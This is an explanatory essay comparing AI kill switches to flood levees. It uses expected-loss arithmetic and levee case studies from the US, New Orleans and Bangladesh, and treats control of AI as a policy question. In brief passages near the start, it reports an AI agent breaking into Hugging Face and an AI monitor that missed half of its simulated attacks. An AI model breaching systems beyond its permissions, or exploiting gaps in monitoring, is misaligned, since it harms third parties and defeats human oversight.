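# Can shutdown safeguards for AI encourage riskier deployment overall?

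## What shutdown safeguards are, and how protection can raise risk

A shutdown safeguard is any arrangement that lets people stop, suspend or slow an AI system already in use. Politicians usually call it a kill switch. It can limit the harm from a failure, but it may also encourage companies to release AI systems more widely and customers to depend on them more heavily. A failure the safeguard does not stop would then do more damage.

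The comparison comes from flood control. A levee is an embankment that keeps a river off the land beside it. Because it holds back most floods, people build on that land, and the rare flood that gets over the top then destroys more than any earlier flood could have.

Several events in 2026 made this a practical question. On June 12 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check nationality at that scale, so the order amounted to a worldwide shutdown of both (Small Wars Journal, *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules*, 2026). In July OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. Two days later, Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers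 of the most powerful systems to keep the means to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down" (Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026). The bill was still in committee in late November (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). By September an Anthropic co-founder had raised the idea of mandatory kill switches (Hall, *What even is an AI kill switch?*, 2026). Klaassen and Frazier's *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) cites a poll in which half of US adults wanted AI development paused.

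### What people can switch off

Most people use AI models over the internet. The models run on chips in data centres, which may belong to the developer or to a cloud company. The developer can close one user's account or withdraw a model from everyone. The data centre's operator can disconnect machines from the network, and whoever controls the electricity can cut the power.

*AI Kill Switches* (2026), a briefing for policymakers by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, notes that the party with technical control at some level may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. An official who wants to stop a problem therefore has to find its source, the least disruptive step that would end it, and the right party to contact.

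Some of the narrower tools already exist. The software company Salesforce sells one that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists broader controls that a data centre could use, including kill switches built into chips and limits on the connections between chips.

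An operator who knows which machines a system is running on can easily stop it. "You literally unplug a cable," Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, told Hall. Vermeer thought doing the same on a global scale would be almost impossible. The strongest systems run across many computers, and no developer can recall a model whose files the public has already downloaded.

### The levee effect

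UNDRR's *Residual risk* (2017), an entry in the United Nations' official disaster vocabulary, defines residual risk as the risk that remains even when effective protective measures are in place, and adds that emergency services must stay ready for it. A levee leaves residual risk because the river may rise higher than the engineers planned for, or the levee may fail at a level it should have held. Hallegatte (2017), in *A Normative Exploration of the Link Between Development, Economic Growth*, observes that seawalls protect an area up to their design standard and often fail totally beyond it.

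A shutdown safeguard can fail in two similar ways. The system may be running somewhere the switch does not reach, or the switch may work but the operator gets no alarm and so has no reason to use it. Anthropic tested the automated monitoring described in its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, one of its earlier models, against 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials of each. The monitor missed half of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time, Axios reports.

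How much harm residual risk can do depends on exposure, which UNDRR's *Exposure* (2017) defines as the people, infrastructure, housing, production capacity and other tangible assets in hazard-prone areas. For AI, exposure must also include activities that would suffer if the protection failed, such as a hospital's scheduling or a bank's fraud checks.

The levee effect occurs when protection itself changes these quantities. Di Baldassarre, Kreibich and colleagues (2018), in *An interdisciplinary research agenda to explore the unintended consequences*, accept that new levees and reservoirs substantially reduce the probability of flooding. Their commentary also describes two side effects that other researchers have found. Protection can attract more settlement and more valuable property, and it can make people complacent and therefore less prepared. Some researchers call this pattern the safe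 development paradox. Measurements of its size and frequency differ from place to place.

### Why people take more risk behind a safeguard

People may build behind a levee for quite different reasons, and the word "complacency" covers only some of them.

Risk compensation means taking more risk because something has become safer. Anti-lock brakes keep a car's wheels from locking during hard braking, and some drivers who had them followed the car in front more closely. Such a driver need not be making a mistake, because he is trading some of the extra safety for a faster trip. The added risk may cancel only part of the safety gain, leaving him safer than before, or it may equal or exceed the gain.

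Moral hazard means taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. According to NBER's *Building in Wildland-Urban Interface Areas Boosts Wildfire Costs* (2020), the federal government pays much of the cost of fighting wildfires in the western United States, and prospective homeowners and local authorities don't consider that cost when deciding where to build. Baylis and Boomhower (2023) calculated in *The Economic Incidence of Wildfire Suppression in the United States* that this free protection can be worth more than 20 percent of a home's value in some places.

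Protection can also raise risk when people wrongly believe it is complete. A family behind a levee, for example, might let its flood insurance lapse because it thinks the river can no longer reach the house. President Trump came close to this view of AI when he said that people "always have something to stop them". Axios pairs his remark with the observation that there is no single plug to pull.

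An AI company might release a model earlier because it can withdraw it later, because customers and bystanders would bear most of the damage, or because its managers overrate the shutdown switch. The release would look the same from outside in each case, but the remedies differ. Hallegatte drew this distinction for floods in an earlier column for the economics site VoxEU. He argued that information and land-use rules should work where people misjudge the risk or leave others to bear the losses, but that where people move to the floodplain for jobs, a ban will fail or do economic harm unless it comes with another way to reach those jobs.

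### A bigger flood and a smaller average loss

Arithmetic can show whether a levee effect leaves people worse off on average. Suppose a town has a 1 in 10 chance of a flood each year, and a flood does $10 million of damage. The expected loss, or the average over many years, is $1 million a year. A levee then cuts the yearly chance of a flood to 1 in 100.

| Situation | Yearly chance of a flood | Damage per flood | Expected loss per year |
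| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No levee | 1 in 10 | $10m | $1m |
| Levee, no new building | 1 in 100 | $10m | $0.1m |
| Levee, damage grows fivefold | 1 in 100 | $50m | $0.5m |
| Levee, damage grows tenfold | 1 in 100 | $100m | $1m |
| Levee, damage grows fifteenfold | 1 in 100 | $150m | $1.5m |

Because the levee made floods ten times rarer, the damage per flood has to grow tenfold before the average yearly loss returns to its original level. Fivefold growth undoes much of the levee's benefit but still leaves the average loss at half what it was. Each flood, however, now costs $50 million, five times as much as before. Judging the levee requires both measures, because the damage from a single flood would make the levee look harmful, while the yearly average would hide the larger loss the town has to get through when a flood comes.

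Which of the two figures matters more depends on who can absorb the loss. Hallegatte explains that the average is a fair guide when losses are small relative to total income and when insurance or government support can spread them over a large population and many unrelated risks. A national flood fund can spread one town's losses this way. It would be harder to spread the losses from the failure of an AI model that thousands of firms rely on, because those firms would all make claims at the same time.

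People also tend to forget a danger they don't see, and Hallegatte expects rarer disasters to make this worse. If the chance of a flood is 1 in 10 each year, a resident has about a 96 percent chance of seeing at least one in thirty years. If it is 1 in 100, that falls to about 26 percent, so most residents could live there for thirty years without seeing the levee overtopped.

A philosophical version of the worry goes much further. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, describe a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks an onlooker for chalk. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not prevent the fall, so giving it to her only makes her fall from higher up. They apply the same reasoning to AI, assuming that a serious safety failure will happen at some point, that it will do more harm the more powerful AI is at the time, and that safety measures delay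 it until AI is more powerful. On those assumptions, safety measures make the expected outcome worse.

The flood table shows where this argument goes wrong for ordinary disasters. At fivefold growth, the first flood behind the levee is worse than the first flood would have been without it. But over a century, the expected toll is ten floods costing $100 million in total for the unprotected town, and one flood costing $50 million for the protected town. If people recover and carry on, total losses are the right measure. The size of the first failure is the right measure only if that failure could be the last, because then protection has no later disasters to prevent. Cappelen and colleagues are concerned with this last kind of harm, and their argument about it is still largely persuasive if one accepts that failure is certain.

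A shutdown safeguard does not fit neatly into their scheme. They class safety nets and cushions, which soften a fall instead of postponing it, as mitigation, and a switch that ends an incident early resembles a net. But they also count devices for cutting the power among the fallible links that any safety measure depends on. A safeguard that works like a net may also encourage more risk, as when a climber who can see a net below her decides to go higher.

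### When a shutdown is worth ordering

A shutdown safeguard does nothing until a person, or a rule that a person wrote, triggers it, whereas a levee holds back a river without anyone making a decision. Triggering the safeguard also does some harm. Feldgoise and colleagues warn that a broader shutdown may cause more collateral damage. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, expects that a shutdown could disrupt daily work around the world and advises organisations to plan for one.

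Let *p* be the chance that a suspected danger is real, *L* the loss if it is real and the system keeps running, and *K* the cost of use. Suppose that a shutdown would prevent the whole loss. Leaving the system on then costs *p* × *L* on average, and switching it off costs *K* for certain. The shutdown is worth ordering when

*p* × *L* > *K*, or equivalently *p* > *K* / *L*.

The use threshold, *K* / *L*, is how probable a disaster must look before the safeguard is worth using. With *K* = 1 and *L* = 100, the threshold is 1 percent.

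The calculation changes if dependence grows. Dependence is the degree to which work and services would suffer if someone switched the system off. It grows when, for example, firms stop training staff to do the job by hand and let their old software go. *K* rises to 40. *L* also rises, to 200, because more is at stake if the system goes wrong, and the threshold is now 20 percent. If a warning had a 10 percent chance of being right, the operator should have shut the system down before dependence grew, because the expected loss was 10 and the cost of shutting down was 1. Now the expected loss has doubled to 20, but the cost is 40, so the operator should leave the system running, even though nobody in this example is careless or greedy.

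The threshold rose because *K* grew fortyfold while *L* only doubled. If both had doubled, it would have stayed at 1 percent, and if *L* had grown faster than *K*, it would have fallen. A switch therefore becomes harder to use when people have nothing to fall back on, not simply because AI is more widely used. A hospital that keeps and practises a paper procedure holds *K* down, so the contingency plans that McEachran recommends to protect individual firms would also make a shutdown easier to order.

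Real shutdowns will differ from this calculation. If switching off would prevent only half the loss, the 20 percent threshold becomes 40 percent. The chance *p* is also a guess, often made in a hurry. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out to Hall that people may have to decide before they have all the information. OpenAI has dealt with this for its own agents by setting a default in advance. When its monitor raises an alarm, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to Axios. This is in effect a very low threshold, which makes sense where a pause causes little disruption, but the rule would be much harder to apply to a model that a country's businesses use all day.

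The threshold also depends on whose costs the decision-maker counts. Suppose a company would bear the whole cost of a shutdown, 40, but only a quarter of the 200 that a disaster would cost, with the rest falling on other people. Its threshold is 40 / 50, or 80 percent. Hall reports that Vermeer doubts the incentives favour using a switch, even where building one is trivial, because a shutdown carries competitive and operational costs. A government department may have the opposite bias. If it would bear only 2 of the 40 but take the blame for all of the 200, its threshold is 1 percent, and it will order shutdowns that do more harm than good.

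### Three questions, and what they leave out

The two sums give three questions to ask of any safeguard, whether it is an earth bank or a piece of software.

1. Did exposure grow? Some growth would have happened anyway. Between 1970 and 2010 the world's population rose by 87 percent and the population of floodplains by 114 percent, in figures that Hallegatte cites. Only the growth that the protection brought about belongs to the levee effect.
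2. Did total expected loss grow? This takes both the chance of a disaster and the damage it would do. In the table, exposure grew in each of the last three rows, but the expected loss ended above its starting point only in the last.
3. Did the safeguard become harder to use? An ordinary levee hardly raises the question, but some flood defences work only if officials open a gate or breach a bank, and those have a use threshold just as an AI shutdown does.

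A yes to all three would still not prove that people are worse off, because people take risks to get something. Floodplains have ports, flat land and cheap transport. Hallegatte built a model to show what follows when the benefits count too. A planner divides capital between a risky area (*R*) and a safe one (*S*), and also decides how much to spend on protection. The expected surplus is

output from *R* and *S* − cost of protection − (*r* + *pX*)*R* − *rS*,

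where *r* is the interest rate, *p* the yearly chance of a disaster and *X* the share of the risky capital that a disaster destroys. Capital in the risky area costs more than capital in the safe one, and the difference is *pX*. Say the interest rate is 5 percent and a flood destroys half of what it reaches. At a 1 in 10 chance of flooding, an investment on the floodplain has to return 10 percent to be worth making. A levee that brings the chance down to 1 in 100 lowers that to 5.5 percent, setting aside what the levee itself costs. Every project that returns something in between is now worth building, and its owner is right to build it.

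The model assumes a benevolent planner with perfect information. Under fairly mild conditions, the planner's best policy as a country grows richer is to make disasters rarer while putting a larger share of its capital at risk, so the loss from each disaster grows faster than the economy. In poorer countries, even the average yearly loss should grow faster than income. This levee effect arises without error or moral hazard. Rising losses are therefore not enough to show that an actual floodplain is badly run, although the model does not show that any floodplain is well run.

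Too much caution also causes losses. In a study of rural Zimbabwe that Hallegatte cites, farmers who faced risk owned on average half as much capital as farmers who did not. Two thirds of the gap came from investments the farmers at risk never made, and only a third came from destruction.

By the last row of the table, the town's average loss has risen from $1 million to $1.5 million a year. If the new buildings bring in an extra $2 million a year, the town is $1.5 million better off, before paying for the levee. A company that releases a useful AI model to more people because it knows it can withdraw the model may be making the same sort of trade. The trade is good only if the benefit is real and people can recover from the worst failure. Even then, the people who gain from the release may not be the people who would suffer from the failure.

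## American levees and the building behind them

The geographer Gilbert White was among the first to argue that flood protection could make floods more costly. He went to Washington in 1934 to work on plans for the Mississippi valley, and was still there when the Flood Control Act of 1936 set the Army Corps of Engineers to building levees and floodwalls across the country. In his 1942 doctoral dissertation on floods, he described what researchers now call the levee effect, as Reuss (1993) explains in *Water Resources People and Issues*. He also warned there that some walls fall short of the standard their planners set.

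The published version, White's *Human Adjustment to Floods* (1945), lists levees among eight things a community can do about floods. It can raise the land, slow the runoff from fields upstream, or hold the river back with levees, channels and reservoirs. It can move people and goods when forecasters predict a flood. It can alter its buildings to reduce water damage (floodproofing), or change how it uses the land, for example by zoning. The last two, public relief and insurance, spread the cost of a flood. White also described at length the benefits of floodplains, including their soil and natural transport routes. Reuss says that White wanted zoning and floodproofing to complement walls or, in some places, replace them.

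White later led a team of six that studied building on the floodplains of American towns. Resources' *The Rush to Build Below the Flood Marks*, a report on their findings, puts spending on flood protection at $4 billion in the 21 years after 1936. The team found the existing data confused and hard to fit together. Even with better data, they would have faced the harder problem of working out how many of the new buildings the levees had attracted.

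### Separating the levee from the growth

Engineers put levees where people live or where officials expect them to live, so a fast-growing suburb may have a levee because it was already growing. To find the levee's effect on building, a researcher has to estimate how much would have been built without it.

*Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2023) examines thousands of levee systems across the United States, using a national levee database and about 70 years of annual land-use records. It compares how fast urban land spread before and after each levee was built, both behind the levees and in the surrounding counties. After construction, growth accelerated more behind the levees than in the surrounding counties. This pattern was stronger in the central and western United States, and it weakened and then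 reversed after the late 1970s.

Comparing with the county accounts for any boom across the whole county, but not for one that officials foresaw on the floodplain itself. The national average also combines places with opposite trends. Of nine counties that Ding and colleagues use as illustrations, three grew significantly faster after the levee, three grew more slowly, and three grew too unevenly to classify.

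Georgic and Klaiber (2022), in *A Flood of Construction*, looked at new homes instead of urban land. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in places that got a levee with the change in places that did not. Suppose builders put up 20 houses a year in a place that then gets a levee, and 40 a year in a place that does not. Some years later the figures are 45 and 60. Building has grown by a factor of 2.25 in the first place and 1.5 in the second, so the levee's estimated effect is the ratio between them, a 50 percent increase. Because the method compares each place with its own past, fixed advantages such as a good harbour do not affect the estimate.

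By this method, new levees raised the rate of home building by more than 50 percent. The estimate depends on the assumption that, without the levees, building would have grown by the same proportion in both kinds of place. If a county built its levee because a developer had already drawn up plans for the land, the estimate would include houses that would have been built anyway. In a second analysis, Georgic and Klaiber found that the effect had shrunk but persisted decades later.

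Longenecker's doctoral thesis at the University of Colorado, *Evaluating the effects of induced development on flood hazards and losses* (2019), applied the same general design to tax records for homes in eight cities. He found that levees were associated with a rise in the total value of homes that a flood could reach. His comparison group was land outside the floodplain, which may attract different buyers and grow for different reasons. Part of the rise may also come from higher prices for the same houses, since people pay more for a house they expect to stay dry.

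In *Time Consistent Infrastructure Investments*, Ouazad and Kahn (2025) studied the effects of the 1936 Act using census data from 1940 to 2010. They tracked differences in house prices and population density between neighbourhoods just inside and just outside the area a levee protects. These neighbourhoods share a city and a job market, so a regional boom is unlikely to explain a gap that opens between them. House prices rose on the protected side, while population density rose in some versions of the analysis and fell in others.

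Their data also give some reason to doubt that levees simply follow growth. The neighbourhoods that got levees had started with lower house values, lower population density and a larger share of minority residents. The Black share of the population then fell in every version of the analysis, which suggests that some of the people who had lived with the floods were no longer there to benefit from the levees.

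Exposure grew when measured by the number of houses or their value. The evidence that levees drew in more people is weaker. In Ouazad and Kahn's model, protection raises prices without adding residents where builders cannot add floor space.

### What half as much building again does to the average loss

Georgic and Klaiber's estimate allows a rough calculation of expected loss, which none of these results measures. If a floodplain has 1,000 houses and builders add 20 a year without a levee, it will have 1,600 after thirty years. If a levee makes building 50% faster, it will have 1,900. Suppose the levee also cuts the yearly chance of a flood from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100, as in the earlier table, and that a flood reaches every house. The average number of houses flooded each year would then be 19 with the levee, compared with 160 without it.

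The result does not depend much on the starting numbers. If building is 50% faster with the levee, the floodplain can never hold more than 1.5 times the houses it would otherwise have had. The average number of flooded houses therefore rises only if the levee cuts the chance of a flood by less than a third, and most levees worth building should cut it by more. Georgic and Klaiber say that development may "partially" offset the benefit of further investment in levees.

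Damage per house may also rise, because water that breaks through a levee may stand deeper than an ordinary flood would have, and the newer houses may be more expensive. In the example, though, damage per house would have to rise more than eightfold before the average loss returned to its original level. That could happen on land that people could hardly have settled without protection, and a national average would not show it.

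### New Orleans from Betsy to Katrina

Burby (2006), in *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy*, argues that New Orleans was such a place. He attributes its losses to two paradoxes. The first is the safe development paradox, with the federal government providing the protection. The second is a local government paradox, in which city and county officials paid too little attention to limiting the danger, although their own citizens would suffer most from it.

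*Reconstruction of New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina* (Kates, Colten and colleagues, 2007) counts 27 major river floods and hurricane disasters in the city's 288 years, about one every 11 years. After each, the city rebuilt and often expanded, and it often raised its levees to a standard based on the last storm. A hurricane in 1915 damaged some 25,000 buildings. The state and a new levee district later filled in part of the shore of Lake Pontchartrain, north of the city, and built a nine-foot seawall, which encouraged more building towards the lake. In 1947 another hurricane sent water over the lakefront levees and into the new suburbs.

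Hurricane Betsy followed in September 1965, displacing more than 300,000 people and destroying 27,000 houses. Kates and colleagues report that the levee system the Corps built afterwards doubled the protected area, and that new suburbs and public housing spread across that area between 1965 and 2000.

The plan for that system, the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Lake Pontchartrain and Vicinity, Louisiana* (1965), went to Congress two months before Hurricane Betsy, with an estimated cost of about $85 million. Its section on benefits lists flood damage prevented separately from "enhancement", the value land gains when protection makes it fit for more profitable use. Louisiana's public works department wrote in support that St. Charles Parish, west of New Orleans, would grow rapidly once the levee and a new interstate highway were complete, and asked the Corps to allow for a boulevard along the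 lake. Kates and colleagues confirm that expected gains from new development helped to justify the project, though they give no percentage for them.

In Orleans Parish, the city proper, however, growth came before protection, according to the same letter from Louisiana. Developers were already building rapidly on the remaining low land, and the department warned of catastrophic loss of life if the government did not protect it.

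The Corps later changed its mind about how much growth the levees would cause. Its planners distinguished "intensification" benefits, which arise when people use land more heavily because it is protected, from "location" benefits, which arise when a new activity moves in because of the protection. After a new analysis in 1982, a Corps budget sheet, *Lake Pontchartrain, La., and Vicinity* (1983), reported little evidence of significant benefits of either kind. The main reason it gave was that greater New Orleans had little nearby land with an appreciably lower risk of hurricane flooding. People who wanted to live in the area would have had to build on low ground with or without the levee.

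This is a serious objection to blaming the levees for the suburbs, but it applies to the region as a whole. It leaves open whether the levees shifted houses within the region, from the higher ground by the river to the drained wetlands by the lake. Kates and colleagues give much of the credit for the expansion to better drainage, and the state, in its letter, gives some to the highway, but nobody has cleanly separated the effects of these two from the effect of the levees.

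Katrina struck on August 29, 2005, and water covered about 80 percent of New Orleans. Kates and colleagues put the deaths in Louisiana at 1,570, most of them in New Orleans, and the city's monetary loss at $40–50 billion, including emergency aid. *Decision-Making Chronology for the Lake Pontchartrain & Vicinity Hurricane Protection Project* (Woolley and Shabman, 2008) puts direct flood damage across greater New Orleans at nearly $28 billion. In the plan it sent to Congress in 1965, the Corps had expected a severe hurricane to do $475 million of damage, or about $3 billion in 2005 prices. Katrina did roughly nine times as much. The comparison is loose, because Katrina was a different storm and Louisiana had told the Corps that its estimate was much too low, but it gives some idea of how much more there was to lose by 2005.

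The water got in for reasons other than the building behind the levees. For forty years people had been building behind defences that were unfinished and weaker than their design. Woolley and Shabman note that most breaches occurred where water overtopped the defences, but that four occurred before it reached the top of the floodwalls. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Army Corps of Engineers* (2005) that the Corps did not expect to complete the system until 2015, nearly 50 years after Congress first authorised it. The estimated cost had risen to $738 million, and much of the increase was due to inflation and design changes. GAO found that different parts were between 60 and 90 percent complete when Katrina arrived.

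Katrina's toll alone is not enough to judge the levees' effect on total losses, which also depends on the storms they kept out between 1965 and 2005. The toll does show that the worst case had become very bad. The city was slow to recover, and four months after the storm its population was about 158,000, down from 437,000.

### When the houses come first

In Orleans Parish, the demand for a levee came partly from building already under way. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave a general explanation for this order of events in a 1977 paper on why governments break good promises, using houses on a floodplain as an example. Ouazad and Kahn quote the passage at the start of their own paper.

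Suppose, as an invented example, that 200 households would each gain $50,000 from living on a floodplain, as long as it stays dry. Without a levee, each would expect to lose $200,000 to floods over the years, so nobody moves in. A levee would cost taxpayers $20 million, twice the $10 million the households would gain together, so the best outcome for the country is an empty floodplain and no levee.

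Now suppose all 200 households build there anyway. A levee would then prevent $40 million of flood damage for $20 million, so a sensible government would build it. The households build because they foresee this. Each ends up $50,000 better off, but the country as a whole is $10 million worse off than if the land had stayed empty. The government could announce beforehand that it would never build a levee, but everyone knows it would change its mind once the houses were up. In Kydland and Prescott's account, a law against building on the floodplain would solve the problem, because there would be no houses to make a levee worthwhile.

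The households in this account understand the flood risk, so better warnings would not change what they do. They are relying on other people's money, which makes this a case of moral hazard.

The households also rely on each other. It would be foolish for one to move in alone, because the government would not build a $20 million levee for a single house. In the example, the levee pays for itself only once there are 100 houses, so the land stays empty unless enough households come to get the levee built. Ouazad and Kahn credit Kousky, Luttmer and Zeckhauser's 2006 theory with showing that private investment and public protection each make the other more worthwhile.

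Ouazad and Kahn tried to estimate how much the broken promise matters. They fitted a model of where people live to their census data and simulated two planners. The first commits to a long-term plan at the start. She builds levees but lets them wear out, because she knows that a promise to maintain them would draw more people to the river. The second makes a new decision each decade. She builds a much larger system, and three to four times as many people move onto the floodplain. This ratio comes from a simulation rather than from the record of any real government, but the model gives a reason to think that expectations about future protection matter as much as the first levee. In the simulation, even a levee that protects for one period and then disappears changes neighbourhoods for more than fifty years.

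New Orleans since Katrina looks more like the planner who decides afresh. While the Corps was strengthening the levees on the city's West Bank, state legislator Ricky Templet told The Washington Times (2009) that the West Bank was "the only land left for large populations to grow". In the same article, geographic researcher Roy Dokka warned that a very large storm could flood up to 70 percent of it. The Corps has since set out plans to keep raising the area's levees and floodwalls until 2078, according to The Waterways Journal's *Corps Releases General Re-evaluation Reports For NOLA-Area Levee Lifts*. The aim is to hold out any storm surge with at least a 1 percent chance of occurring in a given year, which the region must do to qualify for federal flood insurance.

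The same problem can undermine a government's promise to shut down an AI model at the first sign of serious trouble. Once enough hospitals and banks depend on the model, the government may break its promise and shut the model down only if the trouble gets worse. A bank that expects this has less reason to pay for a fallback, and each bank without one increases the harm a shutdown would do.

### A line on a map

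The federal flood insurance programme uses maps that mark the land with at least a 1 percent chance of flooding in any year, which officials call the 100-year floodplain. Building rules are stricter there, and many owners must buy flood insurance. Owners just outside the floodplain don't have to buy it, even where the chance of a flood is only slightly lower.

Sanchez, Lawrimore and colleagues (2024), in *The safe development paradox of the United States regulatory floodplain*, propose that the edge of the mapped floodplain can work like a levee. They measured developed land in 250-metre bands outward from that edge in more than 2,300 counties. By 2019 the band next to the edge held 24 percent of all developed land, about 89,000 square kilometres, which they consider disproportionate. They project that it will also receive about 22 percent of the growth between 2020 and 2060, or some 6,900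 square kilometres. The forecast is rough, with a standard deviation of about 2,800 square kilometres.

Sanchez explains the mechanism in *How We Classify Flood Risk*, NC State's news release about the study. A buyer just outside the line gets the river view without the insurance bill or the building rules, and may take the map to mean that there is no danger. Unlike a levee, the line does not make floods rarer, so it can affect building only through what people believe and what they have to pay.

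The maps may not have caused this concentration. People like living near water, and Sanchez points out that flat land in the mountains of western North Carolina tends to lie along streams. Houses would cluster there even without a map. A stronger test would compare the same land before and after officials drew the line.

Even if the line did change where houses were built, it may have reduced risk. A house built 200 metres outside the mapped zone is usually safer than one built on the riverbank. The rule adds to total risk only if it draws houses away from even safer places, or leads owners just outside the line to drop precautions they would otherwise have taken. The share of land developed near the line does not show which of these happened.

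### Which rules slow the building

Ding and colleagues suggest that regulation and legislation "may have gradually reversed" the levee effect. The timing fits, since Congress created the National Flood Insurance Program in 1968, offering voluntary cover from 1969, and a 1973 law made flood insurance compulsory for properties in flood zones with federally backed mortgages. Towns that joined the program had to regulate building on their floodplains. Buyers who have to pay for flood insurance see some of the risk in its price, and houses on raised foundations suffer less damage in a flood.

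A reversal in the late 1970s would also appear if the best land behind older levees had filled up by then, or if later levees protected less attractive land. Georgic and Klaiber found that a levee's effect fades over the decades, which alone would slow building as the levees aged, whatever Congress did. The insurance programme was national, so it is hard to find similar places without it for comparison.

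The explanation also has a gap, because the programme's rules often stop applying behind a levee. Larry Buss of the Corps said in *Unnatural Disaster*, a 2008 news feature, that once a levee meets the programme's standard, there is no floodplain management behind it and new development can proceed as if the floodplain no longer existed. Longenecker found that accrediting levees in this way cancelled the insurance requirement and left households more vulnerable to losses. So the rules that may have slowed building behind levees in general are weakest behind the levees officials trust most. A law that excused AI developers from other precautions once they had installed an approved kill switch would have the same flaw.

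Burby argues that local governments can reduce disaster losses, despite the two paradoxes, if they prepare comprehensive plans that take hazards seriously. But councils that plan carefully may also differ in other ways, such as how much money they have or how recently their area flooded, so the plans may not account for all of the reduction in losses.

White told Reuss in 1985 that flood insurance should be thoroughly actuarial, with premiums that match the actual risk, including the likely increase in flooding as towns grow. He also wanted towns to write land-use rules as part of a plan for their floodplain, instead of doing the minimum that the federal insurance office required. Actuarial premiums would address both moral hazard and misjudged risk, because owners would pay for the danger whether or not they believed in it. They would also charge an owner just outside the line on the map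 nearly as much as a neighbour just inside it.

### What the case studies have measured

Breen, Kebede and König (2022) reviewed 42 studies of the effect in *The Safe Development Paradox in Flood Risk Management*. They mapped when and where researchers had worked and which remedies they recommended, such as planning controls, insurance and relocation. They did not assess how well the studies supported their conclusions.

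Fusinato, Kobiyama and de Brito (2026), in *When risk reduction backfires*, reviewed 56 case studies published between 2001 and November 2025. They judged that 69.6 percent presented conclusive evidence of the levee effect or the wider safe development paradox, and that only three (5.4 percent) found it absent or reduced. These are percentages of studies, and we can infer little from them about how many levees have the effect, because researchers tend to choose places where they already suspect it and study New Orleans more than a town where nothing happened.

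Fusinato and colleagues found that 42.9 percent of the studies looked only at exposure, and that the share was 68.8 percent among papers from 2024 and 2025. In their view, growth in buildings or population cannot by itself confirm the effect, because it leaves out how people see the risk and how well they can cope with a flood. Yet their figures imply that, of the 56 studies, 39 were counted as conclusive and 24 considered exposure alone. At least seven of the studies counted as conclusive therefore fail to meet the review's own standard.

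The evidence gap is wider for total losses. The review lists three kinds of findings that supported the paradox: more development in protected areas, less preparedness, and more damage from rare, extreme events. A levee could cause all three and still reduce the average yearly loss, as it did in the middle rows of the earlier table. To find out whether a levee reduces total losses, researchers would need to estimate the damage from every size of flood with and without it, including the small floods it stopped. Most of the American studies measure only the development behind levees. Some work outside the United States, notably in Bangladesh, comes closer to measuring total losses by comparing deaths.

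## Flood protection in Bangladesh and in Lismore, Australia

After new levees went up in 1964 at Char Jabbar, a village in Bangladesh, many people moved onto the land behind them. A cyclone in November 1970 drove water over the levees, and the flood killed about 6,000 people. Ferdous, Di Baldassarre and colleagues (2020), in *The interplay between structural flood protection, population density, and flood mortality*, use the village to show how building levees can increase losses and deaths. The example is weaker than it looks because the same cyclone killed hundreds of thousands of people along the coast, so many of those who had moved to Char Jabbar might have died wherever on that coast they lived.

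Stories like this also combine claims of more building, less preparation and higher total losses, each of which needs its own evidence. There is some evidence of more building in Bangladesh and of less preparation in Lismore, a town in the Australian state of New South Wales. Neither case shows that total losses or deaths rose.

### Two banks of the Jamuna

The Jamuna is the main channel of the Brahmaputra in Bangladesh. In the 1960s engineers built an embankment averaging 4.5 metres high along its west bank. The east bank has only a natural levee, a ridge of silt left by the river. Inhabited islands between the banks flood almost every year and shift as the river wears them away.

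*Socio-hydrological spaces in the Jamuna River floodplain in Bangladesh* (Ferdous, 2018) draws on a survey of 863 households, about 1 percent of those along a 30-kilometre stretch. The interviewers visited in 2015 and 2016 and looked for older people, mostly farmers, who could remember floods back to the 1960s. *The Costs of Living with Floods in the Jamuna Floodplain in Bangladesh* (2019) uses the same survey. The table combines results from both papers with census figures.

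| | West bank, behind the embankment | East bank, no embankment | River islands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People per km², 1961 | 600 | 300 | 200 |
| People per km², 2011 | 1,500 | 800 | 400 |
| Average household wealth | $19,000 | $8,000 | $2,500 |
| Yearly income per person | $1,200 | $1,000 | $700 |
| Households below the poverty line | 18% | 15% | 32% |
| Landless households, 1960 | 16% | 18% | 7% |
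| Landless households, 2015 | 28% | 41% | 48% |

Over fifty years, the population of the protected west bank grew 2.5 times, while that of the unprotected east bank grew about 2.7 times. The west bank gained more people per square kilometre (900, compared with 500) because it had twice as many to begin with. If it would have grown at the east bank's rate without the embankment, its larger gain was not a levee effect.

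Two other comparisons by Ferdous and colleagues give more support to the levee effect. The first covers a protected and an unprotected subdistrict elsewhere on the river over about thirty years. Their figures imply that population density rose by roughly 60 percent in the protected subdistrict and 40 percent in the unprotected one. The second compares Sirajganj and Gaibandha, two towns behind the embankment. They grew at similar rates before the 1960s, but Sirajganj grew much faster afterwards. It also has stronger defences, because engineers raised and reinforced its stretch of the embankment in the 1990s. They may have chosen that stretch because there was already more to protect.

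Some of the growth behind the embankment also came from people leaving more dangerous places. A quarter of the west-bank households in the survey had moved there after the river took their land. An island family that moves behind the embankment adds to the exposure there but leaves a place that floods every year, so the move may well reduce the risk for the floodplain as a whole.

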